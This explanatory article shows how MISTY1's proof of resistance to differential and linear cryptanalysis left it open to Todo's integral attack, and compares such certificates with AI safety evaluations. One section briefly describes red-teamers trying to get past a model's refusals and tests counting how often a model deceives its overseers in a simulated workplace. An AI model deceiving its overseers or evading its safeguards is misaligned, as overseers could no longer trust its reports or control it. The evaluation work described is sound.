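# Security certified against named attacks: the MISTY1 cipher and AI safety evaluation

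## What does it mean to call a cipher or an AI system secure?

MISTY1 is a block cipher, an algorithm that uses a secret key to encrypt and decrypt data in fixed-size blocks. Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric presented it in the 1990s in *New Block Encryption Algorithm MISTY*, with a proof that it resists differential and linear cryptanalysis, the two leading attacks of the time. In 2015 Yosuke Todo of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT broke the full cipher in theory with integral cryptanalysis, an attack the proof did not cover. The journal version, *Integral Cryptanalysis on Full MISTY1*, appeared in 2016. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also check their systems against lists of named harms and attacks, and those lists may have similar gaps. Judging whether they do requires knowing what cryptographers mean by "secure" and "broken", and what an evaluator can claim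 after testing an AI system.

### How a block cipher works

*Block Ciphers*, a chapter of the handbook of cryptography by Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), defines a block cipher as a function that takes an n-bit block (the plaintext) and a k-bit key and returns an n-bit block (the ciphertext). For any fixed key, different plaintexts must give different ciphertexts, since otherwise nobody decrypting could be sure which plaintext was sent. In MISTY1, n is 64 and k is 128, so each of the 2^128 keys (about 3.4 × 10^38) gives one way of shuffling the 2^64 possible blocks (about 18 billion billion).

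Ideally the key would pick one shuffle at random from all possible shuffles. For 64-bit blocks, that would take a key of more than 10^21 bits, by the formula in Menezes et al., so designers use a tiny fraction of the shuffles and try to make each one look random. Any regularity that distinguishes the cipher from a random shuffle could help an attacker. Differential, linear and integral cryptanalysis are three ways of finding and using such regularities.

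Designers usually make a cipher look random by running the data through a fairly weak function many times, as Biham and Shamir (1993) describe in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. Each pass is called a round. Their main example, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has sixteen rounds; MISTY1 normally has eight. In every round the cipher mixes in a subkey, a string of bits that it derives from the main key. The mixing operation is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing the same value in twice restores the original. A MISTY1 round runs one 32-bit half of the block through a keyed function and XORs the result into the other half.

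That function contains S-boxes, which are small fixed lookup tables. Heys's *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis* uses one with sixteen entries, which turns 0 into 14, 1 into 4, 2 into 13 and so on. MISTY1 has two: S7, which takes 7 bits and has 128 entries, and S9, which takes 9 bits and has 512. The S-boxes make the cipher nonlinear. XOR and rearranging bits are linear operations, and if a 64-bit cipher used nothing else, an attacker with 65 suitable plaintexts and their ciphertexts could work out the encryption of every other block without learning the key.

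Algebraic degree is one measure of nonlinearity. Each output bit of an S-box is an XOR of products of input bits, and its degree is the number of input bits in the largest product. For example, x1x2 ⊕ x3 has degree 2, and x1 ⊕ x3 has degree 1. Matsui defines the degree of an S-box as the highest degree among its output bits, so S7 has degree 3 and S9 has degree 2.

These degrees are low, and low degree produces a detectable pattern. XORing the values of x1x2 ⊕ x3 over all eight settings of the three bits gives 0, as it does for any formula in three bits with degree 2 or less. The product x1x2x3, which has degree 3, gives 1 because it equals 1 for exactly one setting. Integral cryptanalysis is based on patterns like this. More rounds tend to remove them, because the output of one S-box becomes the input of the next and the degrees can multiply. For example, feeding formulas of degree 2 into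 a formula of degree 3 can produce degree 6.

### What the attacker may do

Whether a cipher is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In cryptography, the attacker wants the key or, failing that, some of the plaintext. Menezes and colleagues explain that cryptographers have long assumed the attacker also sees all the ciphertext and knows every detail of the algorithm except the key.

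Attacks differ in the extra material the attacker has. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has some plaintexts and their ciphertexts. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts and gets the key's owner to encrypt them. A related-key attack also requires encryptions under two or more keys whose relation the attacker knows. Cryptographers ask for resistance to chosen-plaintext attacks even where nobody could realistically mount one, because a cipher that withstands an attacker who chooses the plaintexts also withstands one who only knows some of them or has only ciphertext.

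### When a cipher counts as broken

Perfect secrecy, in which the ciphertext reveals nothing about the plaintext, requires as many bits of key as of message. No block cipher can provide it for more than one block, so "secure" cannot mean unbreakable here. For practical ciphers, Menezes and colleagues write, the best measure of security is, with few exceptions, the resources required by the best attack currently known. Security in this sense depends on what people have found so far, and a new idea can change it without any change to the cipher.

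Cryptographers measure an attack by the data (how many blocks the attacker must obtain), storage and processing it requires. Two attacks work against every block cipher and so limit how secure any of them can be. In exhaustive search, the attacker takes two or three plaintexts with their ciphertexts and tries keys until one fits, which for MISTY1 means up to 2^128 trials. In the second attack, the attacker collects the full codebook, all 2^64 pairs of plaintext and ciphertext under one key, and can then look up any message without the key.

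Matsui reports a prototype MISTY1 chip that encrypted 450 million bits per second. At that speed, one chip would take about 83,000 years to produce the full codebook, and the ciphertexts alone would fill some 150 million terabytes. A billion such chips testing keys at the same rate would need about 1.5 million billion years to try every key. An attacker can buy more processors, but the data has to come from whoever holds the key.

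Academic cryptographers consider a cipher broken once someone finds an attack faster than exhaustive search. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier gives the example of a cipher that takes 2^128 encryptions to break by brute force. An attack that takes 2^110 encryptions counts as a break, even though neither is feasible. It still counts if it requires impractical amounts of chosen plaintext or storage. Schneier calls such a result a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

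Menezes and colleagues use a slightly different definition. They call a cipher computationally secure if exhaustive search and collection of the codebook are both infeasible and no known attack needs both well under 2^k processing and well under 2^n data. MISTY1 is broken by Schneier's rule, because Todo's attack takes fewer steps than exhaustive search. But the attack doesn't break it by the second definition, because even the version that uses the least data needs about three quarters of the full codebook, which is not well under 2^64. Todo calls the attack theoretical and expects no effect on practical use.

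Good arguments still support the stricter convention. The comparison with exhaustive search stays fixed, while an attack's practicality changes with the price of hardware and how much data a user encrypts under one key. Attacks also tend to improve. Schneier notes that most breaks begin with a version of the cipher that has fewer rounds and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later. The drawback of the convention is that a bank or a phone company can learn very little from the word "broken" alone about whether to worry.

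### Differential and linear cryptanalysis

An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same kind of property. Heys calls differential and linear cryptanalysis the two most significant attacks on block ciphers that use a shared secret key, and these are the two the MISTY1 proof covers.

Differential cryptanalysis uses pairs of plaintexts whose difference, meaning their XOR, is chosen by the attacker. XORing the same key into both values doesn't change their difference, because (X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*, so the attacker can track it through this step without knowing the key. The S-boxes do change the difference, but they make some output differences more likely than others. Biham and Shamir show that in the first S-box of DES, one input difference leads to a particular output difference for 16 of the 64 possible inputs, instead of the four an even spread would give. For that input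 difference, half of the 16 conceivable output differences never occur. By chaining likely steps from round to round, the attacker predicts the difference near the end of the cipher, then looks for the key bits that best agree with the prediction. Against the full DES this takes 2^47 chosen plaintexts, while exhaustive search takes 2^55 trials.

Linear cryptanalysis needs only known plaintexts. Matsui (1994), in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, looks for an XOR of certain plaintext and ciphertext bits that equals an XOR of certain key bits with probability noticeably above or below one half. The attack again exploits a bias in an S-box. In the small S-box that Heys uses, the XOR of the second and third input bits equals the XOR of the first, third and fourth output bits for 12 of the 16 inputs. Combining such approximations across rounds weakens the bias, and a weaker bias takes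 more data to detect. For DES reduced to five rounds, Matsui found an expression that holds with probability 0.519. With about 2,800 known plaintexts, an attacker can use it to learn one bit of information about the key, with a 97.7% chance of getting it right.

DES had an earlier, smaller version of the MISTY1 problem. Shortly before Biham and Shamir sent their book to the publisher, Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, revealed that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and chose the S-boxes to defeat it. The team kept this secret for 18 years for reasons of national security. Public reviewers of DES in the 1970s therefore had no published description of an attack that the designers considered important enough to build the cipher around. Strengthening DES against differential cryptanalysis also did not make it equally resistant to linear cryptanalysis. An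 attacker who knows plaintexts but cannot choose them needs about 2^55 of them for the differential attack on full DES and about 2^47 for the linear one. Matsui, who found the linear attack, later designed MISTY1 to resist both.

An attack's name doesn't always show which family it belongs to. Todo treats the "higher-order differential" attack as one of two established ways to build an integral attack, the one that works by estimating algebraic degree, although the name suggests a branch of differential cryptanalysis. Readers who see a claim that a cipher is secure against differential attacks therefore have to check which attacks the claim covers.

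### Certificates and AI safety evaluations

A certificate here means a documented finding that a system meets a stated security or safety claim under stated conditions. The proof for MISTY1 is one, and a standards body's approval of a cipher is another. The assurance a certificate provides depends separately on the threat model it assumes and the attack families it covers. A certificate can assume a powerful attacker but cover only a few families of attack. Todo's attack on MISTY1 requires an attacker who knows the algorithm and chooses plaintexts, which cryptographers normally assume, but it belongs to neither of the two families covered by the proof.

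An AI safety evaluation is a planned set of tests by which a developer, a government institute or an outside firm checks whether an AI model could cause or assist particular harms. To test capability, evaluators might give a language model the technical problems that someone building a biological weapon would have to solve, and compare its answers with those of experts. Poor answers support the claim that the model cannot give serious help with the weapon. To test safeguards, they might hire people to try for a fixed number of hours to get past the model's refusals. If the testers fail, that supports the claim that the safeguards hold against people with similar skill, time and access. To test behaviour, they might put the model in a simulated workplace where it could deceive its overseers, and count how often it does. A low count supports the claim that the model seldom deceives in similar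 situations. All of these results depend on the version of the model, the tools it had and the effort the evaluators put in. A cipher with a 128-bit key is considered broken if an attack takes less work than the 2^128 trials of exhaustive search. AI has no such agreed threshold, so evaluators have to decide for themselves how much failure is too much.

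## What did the proof for MISTY1 cover, and what did it leave out?

Matsui began designing MISTY1 with three policies. The cipher should have "a numerical basis for its security", run reasonably fast in software on any processor, and be fast enough in hardware for networks carrying several hundred million bits per second. For the numerical basis he used a theory by Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen, which puts an upper limit on how well differential and linear cryptanalysis can work. As far as he knew, no earlier cipher designed for practical use had come with such limits.

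### Two measures of resistance

Take a function F with n input bits, a nonzero input difference Δx and an output difference Δy. The differential probability (DP) is the share of inputs for which Δx leads to Δy:

DP(Δx → Δy) = (number of x with F(x) ⊕ F(x ⊕ Δx) = Δy) / 2^n

Biham and Shamir's example from DES, with 16 of 64 inputs, has a DP of 1/4.

The linear measure compares an XOR of some input bits with an XOR of some output bits. If the two are equal for a fraction q of all inputs, the linear probability is LP = (2q − 1)^2. LP is 0 when they are equal for half the inputs, because the attacker then learns nothing, and 1 when they are always or never equal. The approximation in Heys's small S-box, which holds for 12 of 16 inputs, has an LP of 1/4.

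An attacker will use the best pattern available, so a function's score is its highest DP or LP. Functions inside a cipher also depend on a key, so Matsui averages over all keys. His design paper defines the measure as the average of the highest values for each key. *New Structure of Block Ciphers with Provable Security*, his earlier 1996 paper containing the proofs, instead averages each pattern over the keys and then takes the highest average. The proved limit therefore applies to how well a pattern works on average over all keys when the attacker picks it without knowing the key.

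Low probabilities make attacks harder. The 2002 *Cryptography Edition* of Mitsubishi Electric's technical magazine, *Mitsubishi Electric Advance*, explains that the amount of data an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the probability.

Before Nyberg and Knudsen, designers usually estimated resistance by following one path of differences, called a characteristic, through the cipher and multiplying the probabilities of each round. But an attacker only needs the right difference at the start and at the end, and many paths can connect the two. The start and end differences together are called a differential, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths between them. A differential can therefore be likely even when no single path is, so a designer has to put a limit on the sum to prove resistance.

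### Why three rounds square the probability

Nyberg and Knudsen's *Provable Security Against a Differential Attack* gives such a limit for ciphers that, like DES and MISTY1, change one half of the block in each round. If no round function has a DP above p, no differential over four or more rounds has a probability above 2p^2. Three rounds are enough if the functions are bijective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Aoki and Ohta's *Strict Evaluation of the Maximum Average of Differential Probability* later lowered the limit to p^2 for bijective functions, and Matsui used that version.

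For three rounds, let a, b and c be the differences that enter the functions in rounds one, two and three. The differential's input difference fixes a, and its output difference fixes c. Round two XORs its function's output into the half that carried a, and the result enters the round-three function. The output difference of the round-two function must therefore be a ⊕ c.

If a and c are equal, the round-two function has an output difference of zero, and because it is bijective, its input difference b must be zero too. The difference a can't also be zero, or the two plaintexts would be identical. So the functions in rounds one and three must each turn a nonzero difference into one particular result. Each does so with probability at most p, so the probability that both do is at most p^2.

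Now suppose a and c differ. Then b is not zero, so round two contributes a factor of at most p. At least one of a and c is also nonzero, so another round contributes a second such factor. If b can take several values, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total is still at most p^2.

The argument works only if the functions are bijective. Otherwise a difference could enter round two and disappear there, and the attacker would need only one unlikely step to occur. A parallel argument gives the same limit for linear probability.

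In the 1996 paper, Matsui extended the result to blocks that split into unequal parts of n1 and n2 bits, with n1 the larger. If the three functions have limits p1, p2 and p3, the limit for the whole is the largest of p1p2, p2p3 and 2^(n1−n2) × p1p3. The factor 2^(n1−n2) appears because the cipher shortens the longer part before XORing it into the shorter one. This leaves n1 − n2 bits of an intermediate difference undetermined, so the proof has to sum over all their possible values.

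### From the S-boxes to 2^-56

Matsui applied these results repeatedly. Each round of MISTY1 uses a function called FO, which has a small three-round structure. The functions inside FO, called FI, have the same kind of structure and are built from S-boxes.

| Component | Width in bits | Built from | Highest average DP or LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7 | 7 | lookup table | 2^-6 |
| S9 | 9 | lookup table | 2^-8 |
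| FI | 16 | S9, S7, S9 | 2^-14 |
| FO | 32 | three FI functions | 2^-28 |
| MISTY1 | 64 | three or more FO functions | 2^-56 |

The S-box values are the lowest possible. In S7, no input difference produces any given output difference for more than 2 of the 128 inputs. This maximum cannot be lower than 2, because x and x ⊕ Δx always produce the same output difference. In S9, the maximum is 2 of 512 inputs.

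For FI, the parts are 9 and 7 bits wide, so the extra factor is 2^2. The three quantities, 2^-8 × 2^-6, 2^-6 × 2^-8 and 2^2 × 2^-8 × 2^-8, all equal 2^-14. Squaring gives 2^-28 for FO, and squaring again gives 2^-56 for the cipher.

Matsui deliberately chose the unequal split into 9 and 7 bits. With two 8-bit S-boxes, the best value he could expect was 2^-6 each, and the limit for the whole cipher would have been 2^-48. The 9/7 split lowered that limit by a factor of 256, but made software slower and allowed less parallel computation.

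A limit of 2^-56 means that an attacker using a single differential needs at least roughly 2^56 blocks, or 1/256 of the full codebook. Matsui's prototype chip would need more than 300 years to encrypt that many blocks, which is reassuring in practice. But the limit is the same for eight rounds as for three, so the theorem alone does not exclude a differential attack that uses 2^56 chosen plaintexts and takes less work than exhaustive search, which would count as a break.

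Other evidence makes a successful differential or linear attack unlikely. *A Description of the MISTY1 Encryption Algorithm* (Ohta and Matsui, 2000) gives a probability of 2^-140 for both differential and linear characteristics over eight rounds, compared with 2^-62 (differential) and 2^-46 (linear) for DES. However, these figures are for single paths, and only the 2^-56 limit applies to the sum over all paths.

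### The conditions

Matsui's derivation of 2^-56 holds "whenever all subkey bits are independent", because the proof multiplies probabilities from different rounds. MISTY1 does not meet this condition, since it derives the 1,216 subkey bits used in its eight rounds from a 128-bit key. Even three rounds use 336 subkey bits in their FO functions. Nyberg and Knudsen applied the requirement to their own prototype cipher, which has six rounds with a 33-bit subkey each, and concluded that it needs at least 198 key bits.

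Matsui used a short key and expanded it simply for practical reasons. He kept the expanded key to 256 bits so that even a smart card could hold it in memory, and compensated by making every round depend on all 128 key bits. Knudsen and Mathiassen note in *On the Role of Key Schedules in Attacks on Iterated Ciphers* that the theory of both attacks assumes independent round keys, while real ciphers very often compute them from a short key. In their experiments, ciphers with complex key schedules resisted the two attacks better than ciphers with simpler ones. So the assumption is a reasonable approximation for some designs and a poorer one for others, and the proof for MISTY1 cannot establish how well it fits MISTY1.

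Another limitation is that the proof averages over keys, while a user encrypts under one key. Designers often assume that any given key behaves much like the average. *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours* (2025) describes this assumption as "known to be invalid in general" and gives the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, where the probabilities of all two-round characteristics depend heavily on the key. An average does limit how many keys can be exceptions. If a differential has an average probability of at most 2^-56, its probability can reach 2^-46 for at most one key in 1,024, but with 128-bit keys that still allows up to 2^118 exceptions.

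The definitions also assume that the cipher encrypts both plaintexts in a pair under the same key, so the proof does not cover related-key attacks.

Finally, the theory considers one differential or one linear approximation at a time. Vaudenay's *Resistance Against General Iterated Attacks* classifies attacks by how many plaintexts they examine together in each trial. Basic linear cryptanalysis examines one and basic differential cryptanalysis examines two. Integral cryptanalysis uses a carefully chosen set of thousands, and a limit on what an attacker can learn from pairs does not directly limit what the attacker can learn from such a set.

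### The FL functions

Matsui added a simple function called FL "for the purpose of avoiding possible attacks other than differential and linear cryptanalysis". MISTY1 applies a pair of FL functions before the first round and after every second round, including the last, for ten in all.

FL splits its 32-bit input into left and right halves. It ANDs the left half with 16 key bits and XORs the result into the right half. Then it ORs the new right half with another 16 key bits and XORs the result into the left half. In the AND step, a key bit of 1 leaves the data bit unchanged, and a key bit of 0 sets it to 0. In the OR step, a key bit of 0 leaves the data bit unchanged, and a key bit of 1 sets it to 1. The key therefore determines which data bits affect which others, so an attacker who doesn't know the key doesn't know the exact form of the function.

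Matsui wanted FL to be linear for any fixed key. A linear function leaves the DP and LP of the cipher unchanged, so he could add FL without redoing the proof. It also leaves the algebraic degree unchanged, but FL can still disrupt a pattern that depends on low degree by mixing bits in a way that varies with the key. Matsui gave no figure for how much protection FL adds against any attack.

Tanaka and Kaneko later attacked up to six rounds of a MISTY1 variant without FL, using higher-order differential cryptanalysis, a degree-based method related to integral cryptanalysis. The 2^-56 limit also applies to that variant, under the same assumption about subkeys, because the variant has more than three rounds of FO functions. Tsunoo, Saito and colleagues reported 12th-order differentials in three rounds with FL included, in *Finding Higher Order Differentials of MISTY1* (2012). A 12th-order differential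 is a pattern in the XOR of 2^12, or 4,096, related outputs. Three rounds were therefore enough for the proof, which concerns pairs of plaintexts, but larger sets of plaintexts still produced a pattern after three rounds.

### How Matsui chose the S-boxes

Matsui's criteria for the S-boxes show most clearly what the proof encouraged him to protect. He listed three, in this order: the average differential and linear probability must be minimal, the hardware delay should be as short as possible, and the algebraic degree should be high, "if possible".

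To meet the first criterion, Matsui used power functions over finite fields, which treat a string of 7 or 9 bits as a single number in a special arithmetic and raise it to a fixed power. Certain powers give the minimum DP and LP, which is 2^-6 for S7 and 2^-8 for S9. Applying a linear transformation to the result changes the circuit but not the DP or LP, so he could search many candidates for one that was cheap to build.

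He compared candidates by hardware length. For a single output bit, this is the number of terms XORed together in its formula. The length of the whole S-box is that of its longest formula. Among the functions he searched, a higher degree always meant longer formulas:

| Algebraic degree | Fewest terms in any output bit, S7 | Fewest terms in any output bit, S9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 27 |
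| 4 or more | 21 | 27 |

For S7, Matsui judged 21 terms too long and chose degree 3. The shortest S-box of that degree had 13 terms in its longest formula, and there was only one, apart from the order of the output bits. For S9, he judged 27 terms too long and chose degree 2. Nine functions tied for the shortest, with 12 terms, and he picked one at random. He then added a constant to the output of each S-box. Both degrees were well below the maximum for a bijective S-box, which is 6 for 7 bits and 8 for 9 bits.

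The saving in speed was probably modest for each S-box, because adding 12 or 13 terms takes four layers of two-input XOR gates and adding 21 or 27 takes five. But the prototype chip had separate circuits for all eight rounds, with 72 S-boxes in total, so extra gates and layers would have added up. Matsui gave degree an even lower priority in 1996, when he based S7 on a 17th power and S9 on a 5th power, both of which have degree 2 by the rule in his design paper. He wrote that he had chosen those tables for "a purely hardware reason".

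The emphasis on hardware helped MISTY1 commercially. According to Mitsubishi Electric Advance, the group that designed the encryption for third-generation mobile phones started from MISTY1 mainly because it was essentially the only existing cipher that fitted within 10,000 logic gates. But the proof gave Matsui no reason to choose a higher degree, which would have made the circuits larger without improving the 2^-56 limit. Todo's attack later exploited the low degrees.

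In the 1996 paper, Matsui suggested that using S-boxes of different sizes would make it difficult to attack the cipher algebraically, for example by describing the whole cipher with a simple formula. He expected this but did not prove it.

### What "provably secure" meant

In his design paper, Matsui used "provably secure" in a much narrower sense than the phrase suggests. He called a function provably secure if its average differential and linear probabilities had been proved "sufficiently small", and he set no threshold for "sufficiently". He wrote that this was not information-theoretic security, which holds however much computing power an attacker has, but called it "a good starting point" for discussing secure block ciphers.

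Specialists knew this well before 2015. In 1999, Vaudenay warned that such proofs concern particular kinds of attack in a sharply defined model and do not mean "unbreakability". He noted that other attacks had already broken Nyberg and Knudsen's own prototype ciphers, while no attacks on MISTY were known at the time. In a 2002 article, Mitsubishi Electric promoted "provable security" as a major benefit of MISTY and named the two attacks the proof addressed. In the same article, Matsui and his colleague Toshio Tokita wrote that only the accumulation of third-party evaluations can establish that an encryption method is reliable.

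## How did integral cryptanalysis break the full cipher?

In integral cryptanalysis, the attacker chooses a large set of plaintexts for which some bits partway through the cipher must XOR to zero across the set, whatever the key is. Todo found such sets for six of MISTY1's eight rounds. This required a new way of tracking these sums and a weakness in S7 that does not involve pairs of plaintexts.

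### Why some sums must be zero

In the earlier three-bit example, x1x2 ⊕ x3 summed to 0 over all eight settings and x1x2x3 summed to 1. The product x1x2 equals 1 for two settings, one with x3 = 0 and one with x3 = 1, and these two 1s cancel. Any product that omits one of the varying bits also sums to 0, because flipping that bit doesn't change the product, so its 1s come in pairs. The product x1x2x3 includes all three bits and equals 1 only when they are all 1, so it sums to 1.

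In general, if d + 1 bits take every combination of values while the other bits stay fixed, every formula of degree d or less sums to 0 over those inputs. The attacker can use this without knowing the key, because XORing unknown key bits into the inputs only adds terms of lower degree. For example, x1x2 becomes (x1 ⊕ k1)(x2 ⊕ k2), which expands to x1x2 ⊕ k2x1 ⊕ k1x2 ⊕ k1k2.

A set of values is balanced in a bit if that bit XORs to 0 over the set. An integral characteristic is a guarantee that a particular set of plaintexts will be balanced in certain bits after a certain number of rounds, under every key. It always holds, unlike a differential, which holds only with some probability.

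Integral cryptanalysis is about as old as MISTY1. Todo traces it to a paper on the cipher Square by Joan Daemen, Lars Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen, published in the same 1997 conference volume as Matsui's design paper. The related method based on algebraic degree dates from 1994. Knudsen contributed to both methods, and his theory with Nyberg underlies the MISTY1 proof.

Knudsen and Wagner (2002), in *Integral Cryptanalysis*, describe the attack in general form. They point out that it uses a relationship among many encryptions, so it applies to a number of ciphers that are not vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. They also find it especially well suited to ciphers built mainly from bijective components. A bijective function that receives every possible input once returns every possible output once. Matsui's proof also needs bijective functions, so the design choice that made the proof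 possible also helped integral attacks.

### How a characteristic tests key guesses

A characteristic that covers the first six rounds of an eight-round cipher describes values the attacker cannot see. To compute them, the attacker guesses the key bits used after that point, undoes the last rounds for all the ciphertexts, and XORs the results. The correct guess always gives 0 in the balanced bits. If there are seven balanced bits, a wrong guess also gives 0 in all of them about once in 128 times, because its result is essentially random. The attacker then checks the remaining guesses against known plaintexts.

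The length of the characteristic matters a lot because the attacker must guess more key bits for each round it doesn't cover. Before 2015, the best integral characteristics for MISTY1 covered four rounds.

### The division property

Earlier integral attacks tracked rather coarse facts about a set, such as whether it contained every possible value or was balanced. Todo (2015), in *Structural Evaluation by Generalized Integral Property*, observed that these facts don't clearly use algebraic degree, so they tend to give poor results against ciphers with low-degree functions. MISTY1 has such functions, since its S-boxes have degree 2 and 3. Todo introduced the division property to make use of algebraic degree.

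A collection of n-bit values, possibly with repeats, has the division property D(n, k) if every product of fewer than k different bits XORs to 0 over the whole collection. The XOR for products of k or more bits is treated as unknown, since in a real cipher it may depend on the key. A higher k is a stronger guarantee because it covers more products.

Todo's example has ten 4-bit values: 0000, 0011 (three times), 0101, 0110, 1000, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Numbering the bits from left to right gives these counts:

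| Product | How many of the ten values make it 1 | XOR over the collection |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 4, 4, 6 and 6 | 0 for each |
| x3x4 | 4 | 0 |
| Each of the other five pairs | 2 | 0 |
| x1x2x3, x1x2x4, x1x3x4 | 1 each | 1 for each |
| x2x3x4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1x2x3x4 | 0 | 0 |

Every product of one or two bits sums to 0, and some products of three bits do not, so k is 3. Any formula of degree 2 or less therefore sums to 0 over these values, even though the values look irregular and no group of bits runs evenly through all its combinations. This is useful because a set of plaintexts soon loses its regular structure inside a cipher, but some formulas may still be guaranteed to sum to 0.

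The older facts are special cases of the division property. A collection with an even number of members that is balanced in every bit has k ≥ 2, and a set that contains every n-bit value once has k = n. The division property also covers the values of k in between.

An S-box usually lowers k by an amount that depends on the S-box's degree. If the degree is d, a product of w output bits has degree at most w × d in the input bits, so it must sum to 0 whenever w × d is less than k. The new value of k is therefore the old one divided by d and rounded up. For example, an S-box of degree 3 lowers a k of 6 to 2. But if k equals n, a bijective S-box leaves it unchanged.

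Todo first applied this to general cipher structures, assuming that the attacker knew only the degree of the S-boxes. The method also improved results for designs other than block ciphers. For ten rounds of Keccak-f, the function at the core of the SHA-3 hash standard, it cut the number of chosen inputs needed to detect a pattern from 2^1025 to 2^515. Both numbers are far too large for a practical attack, but the reduction shows how much earlier methods had overestimated the inputs needed.

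### The weakness in S7

For MISTY1, Todo used the published formulas of the S-boxes instead of their degrees alone. He calculated the highest degree that a product of output bits actually reaches. In a bijective 7-bit S-box of degree 3, a product of two output bits could have degree 6. In S7, no product of two or three output bits goes above 5:

| Number of S7 output bits multiplied | Degree in a degree-3 table without the weakness | Degree in S7 |
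|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

The difference matters when the input set to S7 has k = 6. Products of up to three output bits have degree 5 or less, so they sum to 0, and the output set has k = 4 instead of the 2 given by the general rule. For every other value of k, the result for S7 matches the general rule. S9 has no comparable weakness, and Todo calls it essentially optimal among 9-bit S-boxes of degree 2.

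Part of this was already known. In 2000, while explaining an attack on a reduced version of MISTY1, Babbage and Frisch observed that the product of any two output bits of S7 has degree at most 5. Todo notes that his observation about S7 follows from a theorem in *On the Influence of the Algebraic Degree of F⁻¹* (Boura and Canteaut, 2013), which links the degree of a repeated function to the degree of its inverse. The new part in 2015 was a method for tracking the consequences of such a fact through many rounds.

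### Six rounds instead of four

Todo wrote a program to track the division property through MISTY1. It divides the 64-bit block into eight 7-bit pieces and four 2-bit pieces, to match how the S-boxes split the data, and keeps a separate k for each piece. XORing and copying data mix the pieces, so a single list of twelve k values soon isn't enough, and the program keeps many. Each list marks a type of product whose sum is no longer guaranteed to be 0.

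The starting set has 2^63 members, because one of the first seven bits is fixed and the other 63 bits take every combination of values. The first piece therefore starts with k = 6, and all the others start at their maximum. There is still a single list after one round, but there are 2,596 after three rounds and more than 12 million after the FL layer that follows the fourth. A few broad lists then come to cover most types of product, so the number falls, and 131 remain after the sixth round. None of them covers a single bit among the first seven, so those seven bits are guaranteed to be balanced.

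The search took about a day on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a faster version took under 13 minutes. Nobody can check the result by encrypting 2^63 plaintexts, but Todo tested a smaller part of the cipher, the 16-bit function FI. For each possible starting property, he generated 100 random collections of inputs, and the results agreed with his calculated tables.

He also applied the new method to a known four-round characteristic. Earlier researchers had shown that it balanced 7 bits, and he proved that it balanced 16.

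The search depended on the weakness in S7. When Todo changed the program so that S7 followed the general rule, the program could no longer construct the six-round characteristic. This is good evidence that an S-box without the weakness would have stopped this attack, but it doesn't prove that the cipher would have been secure against integral cryptanalysis. The program treats a sum as unknown whenever its rules cannot guarantee that the sum is 0, so it could miss a characteristic that exists.

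The FL functions, which Matsui added against attacks other than the two in his proof, did give some protection. Todo found that the characteristic would cover seven rounds if the FL layer after the sixth round were removed. The FL functions also increased the number of plaintexts the attack needed, because the characteristic starts after the first FL layer and the attacker has to allow for that layer's unknown key bits.

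### What the attacks cost

With one six-round characteristic, Todo's attack needs 2^64 − 2^62 (about 2^63.58) chosen plaintexts and takes as much time as 2^121 encryptions. That is 128 times faster than exhaustive search, because only about one in 128 wrong keys passes the check on the seven balanced bits.

Using more characteristics rejects more keys but requires more plaintexts and more testing. A second characteristic lowers the time to 2^114, and a third to 2^108.5. Four give the lowest time, 2^108.3, with 2^64 − 2^56 (about 2^63.994) chosen plaintexts. A fifth would make the attack slightly slower. Earlier versions of the paper gave a slightly lower minimum time, and most accounts of the attack from 2015 use 2^107.3.

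Todo presented his result at the Crypto 2015 conference, where it won the best paper award. The evening before Todo's talk, Achiya Bar-On, who had just begun a doctorate under Nathan Keller at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, gave a short presentation of an improvement that made the attack much faster. The slides, *Making a Best Paper Bester* (Bar-On, 2015), give a time of 2^69.5 and conclude that MISTY1 provides "at most" 2^70 security instead of the expected 2^128.

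Bar-On used the same six-round characteristic, but in both directions. MISTY1 decrypts with almost the same structure as it encrypts, so a pattern in encryption has a counterpart in decryption, and the decryption pattern was more useful for finding the key. The abstract of *A 2^70 Attack on the Full MISTY1* (Bar-On, 2015) says the attack needs the full codebook. The version he later published with Keller needs slightly less. Its first stage finds the equivalent of 49 key bits in the time of 2^64 encryptions, using all but 2^50 of the possible blocks. The attacker can find the rest of the key in 2^79 encryptions without further data, or collect nearly all the remaining blocks and finish in 2^69.5.

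The table compares these attacks. The last column gives the time a billion of Matsui's prototype chips would need for the same number of encryptions, ignoring memory and the time taken to collect the data.

| Attack | Blocks needed | Share of full codebook | Time in encryptions | Time on a billion chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2 or 3 | almost none | up to 2^128 | 1.5 million billion years |
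| Todo, least data | 2^64 − 2^62 | 75% | 2^121 | 12 trillion years |
| Todo, least time | 2^64 − 2^56 | 99.6% | 2^108.3 | 1.8 billion years |
| Bar-On and Keller, less data | 2^64 − 2^50 | over 99.99% | 2^79 | 2.7 years |
| Bar-On and Keller, least time | 2^64 − 2^36 | over 99.99% | 2^69.5 | 33 hours |

A very rich attacker could now afford the computing time but still couldn't get the data, because the key's owner would have to encrypt or decrypt nearly every possible block for them under a single key. An attacker with 99.6% of the codebook can read 99.6% of all possible blocks by looking them up. Finding the key would reveal the rest and make the table unnecessary, a small gain for so much effort. Changing the key well before it has encrypted 2^63 blocks prevents all four attacks.

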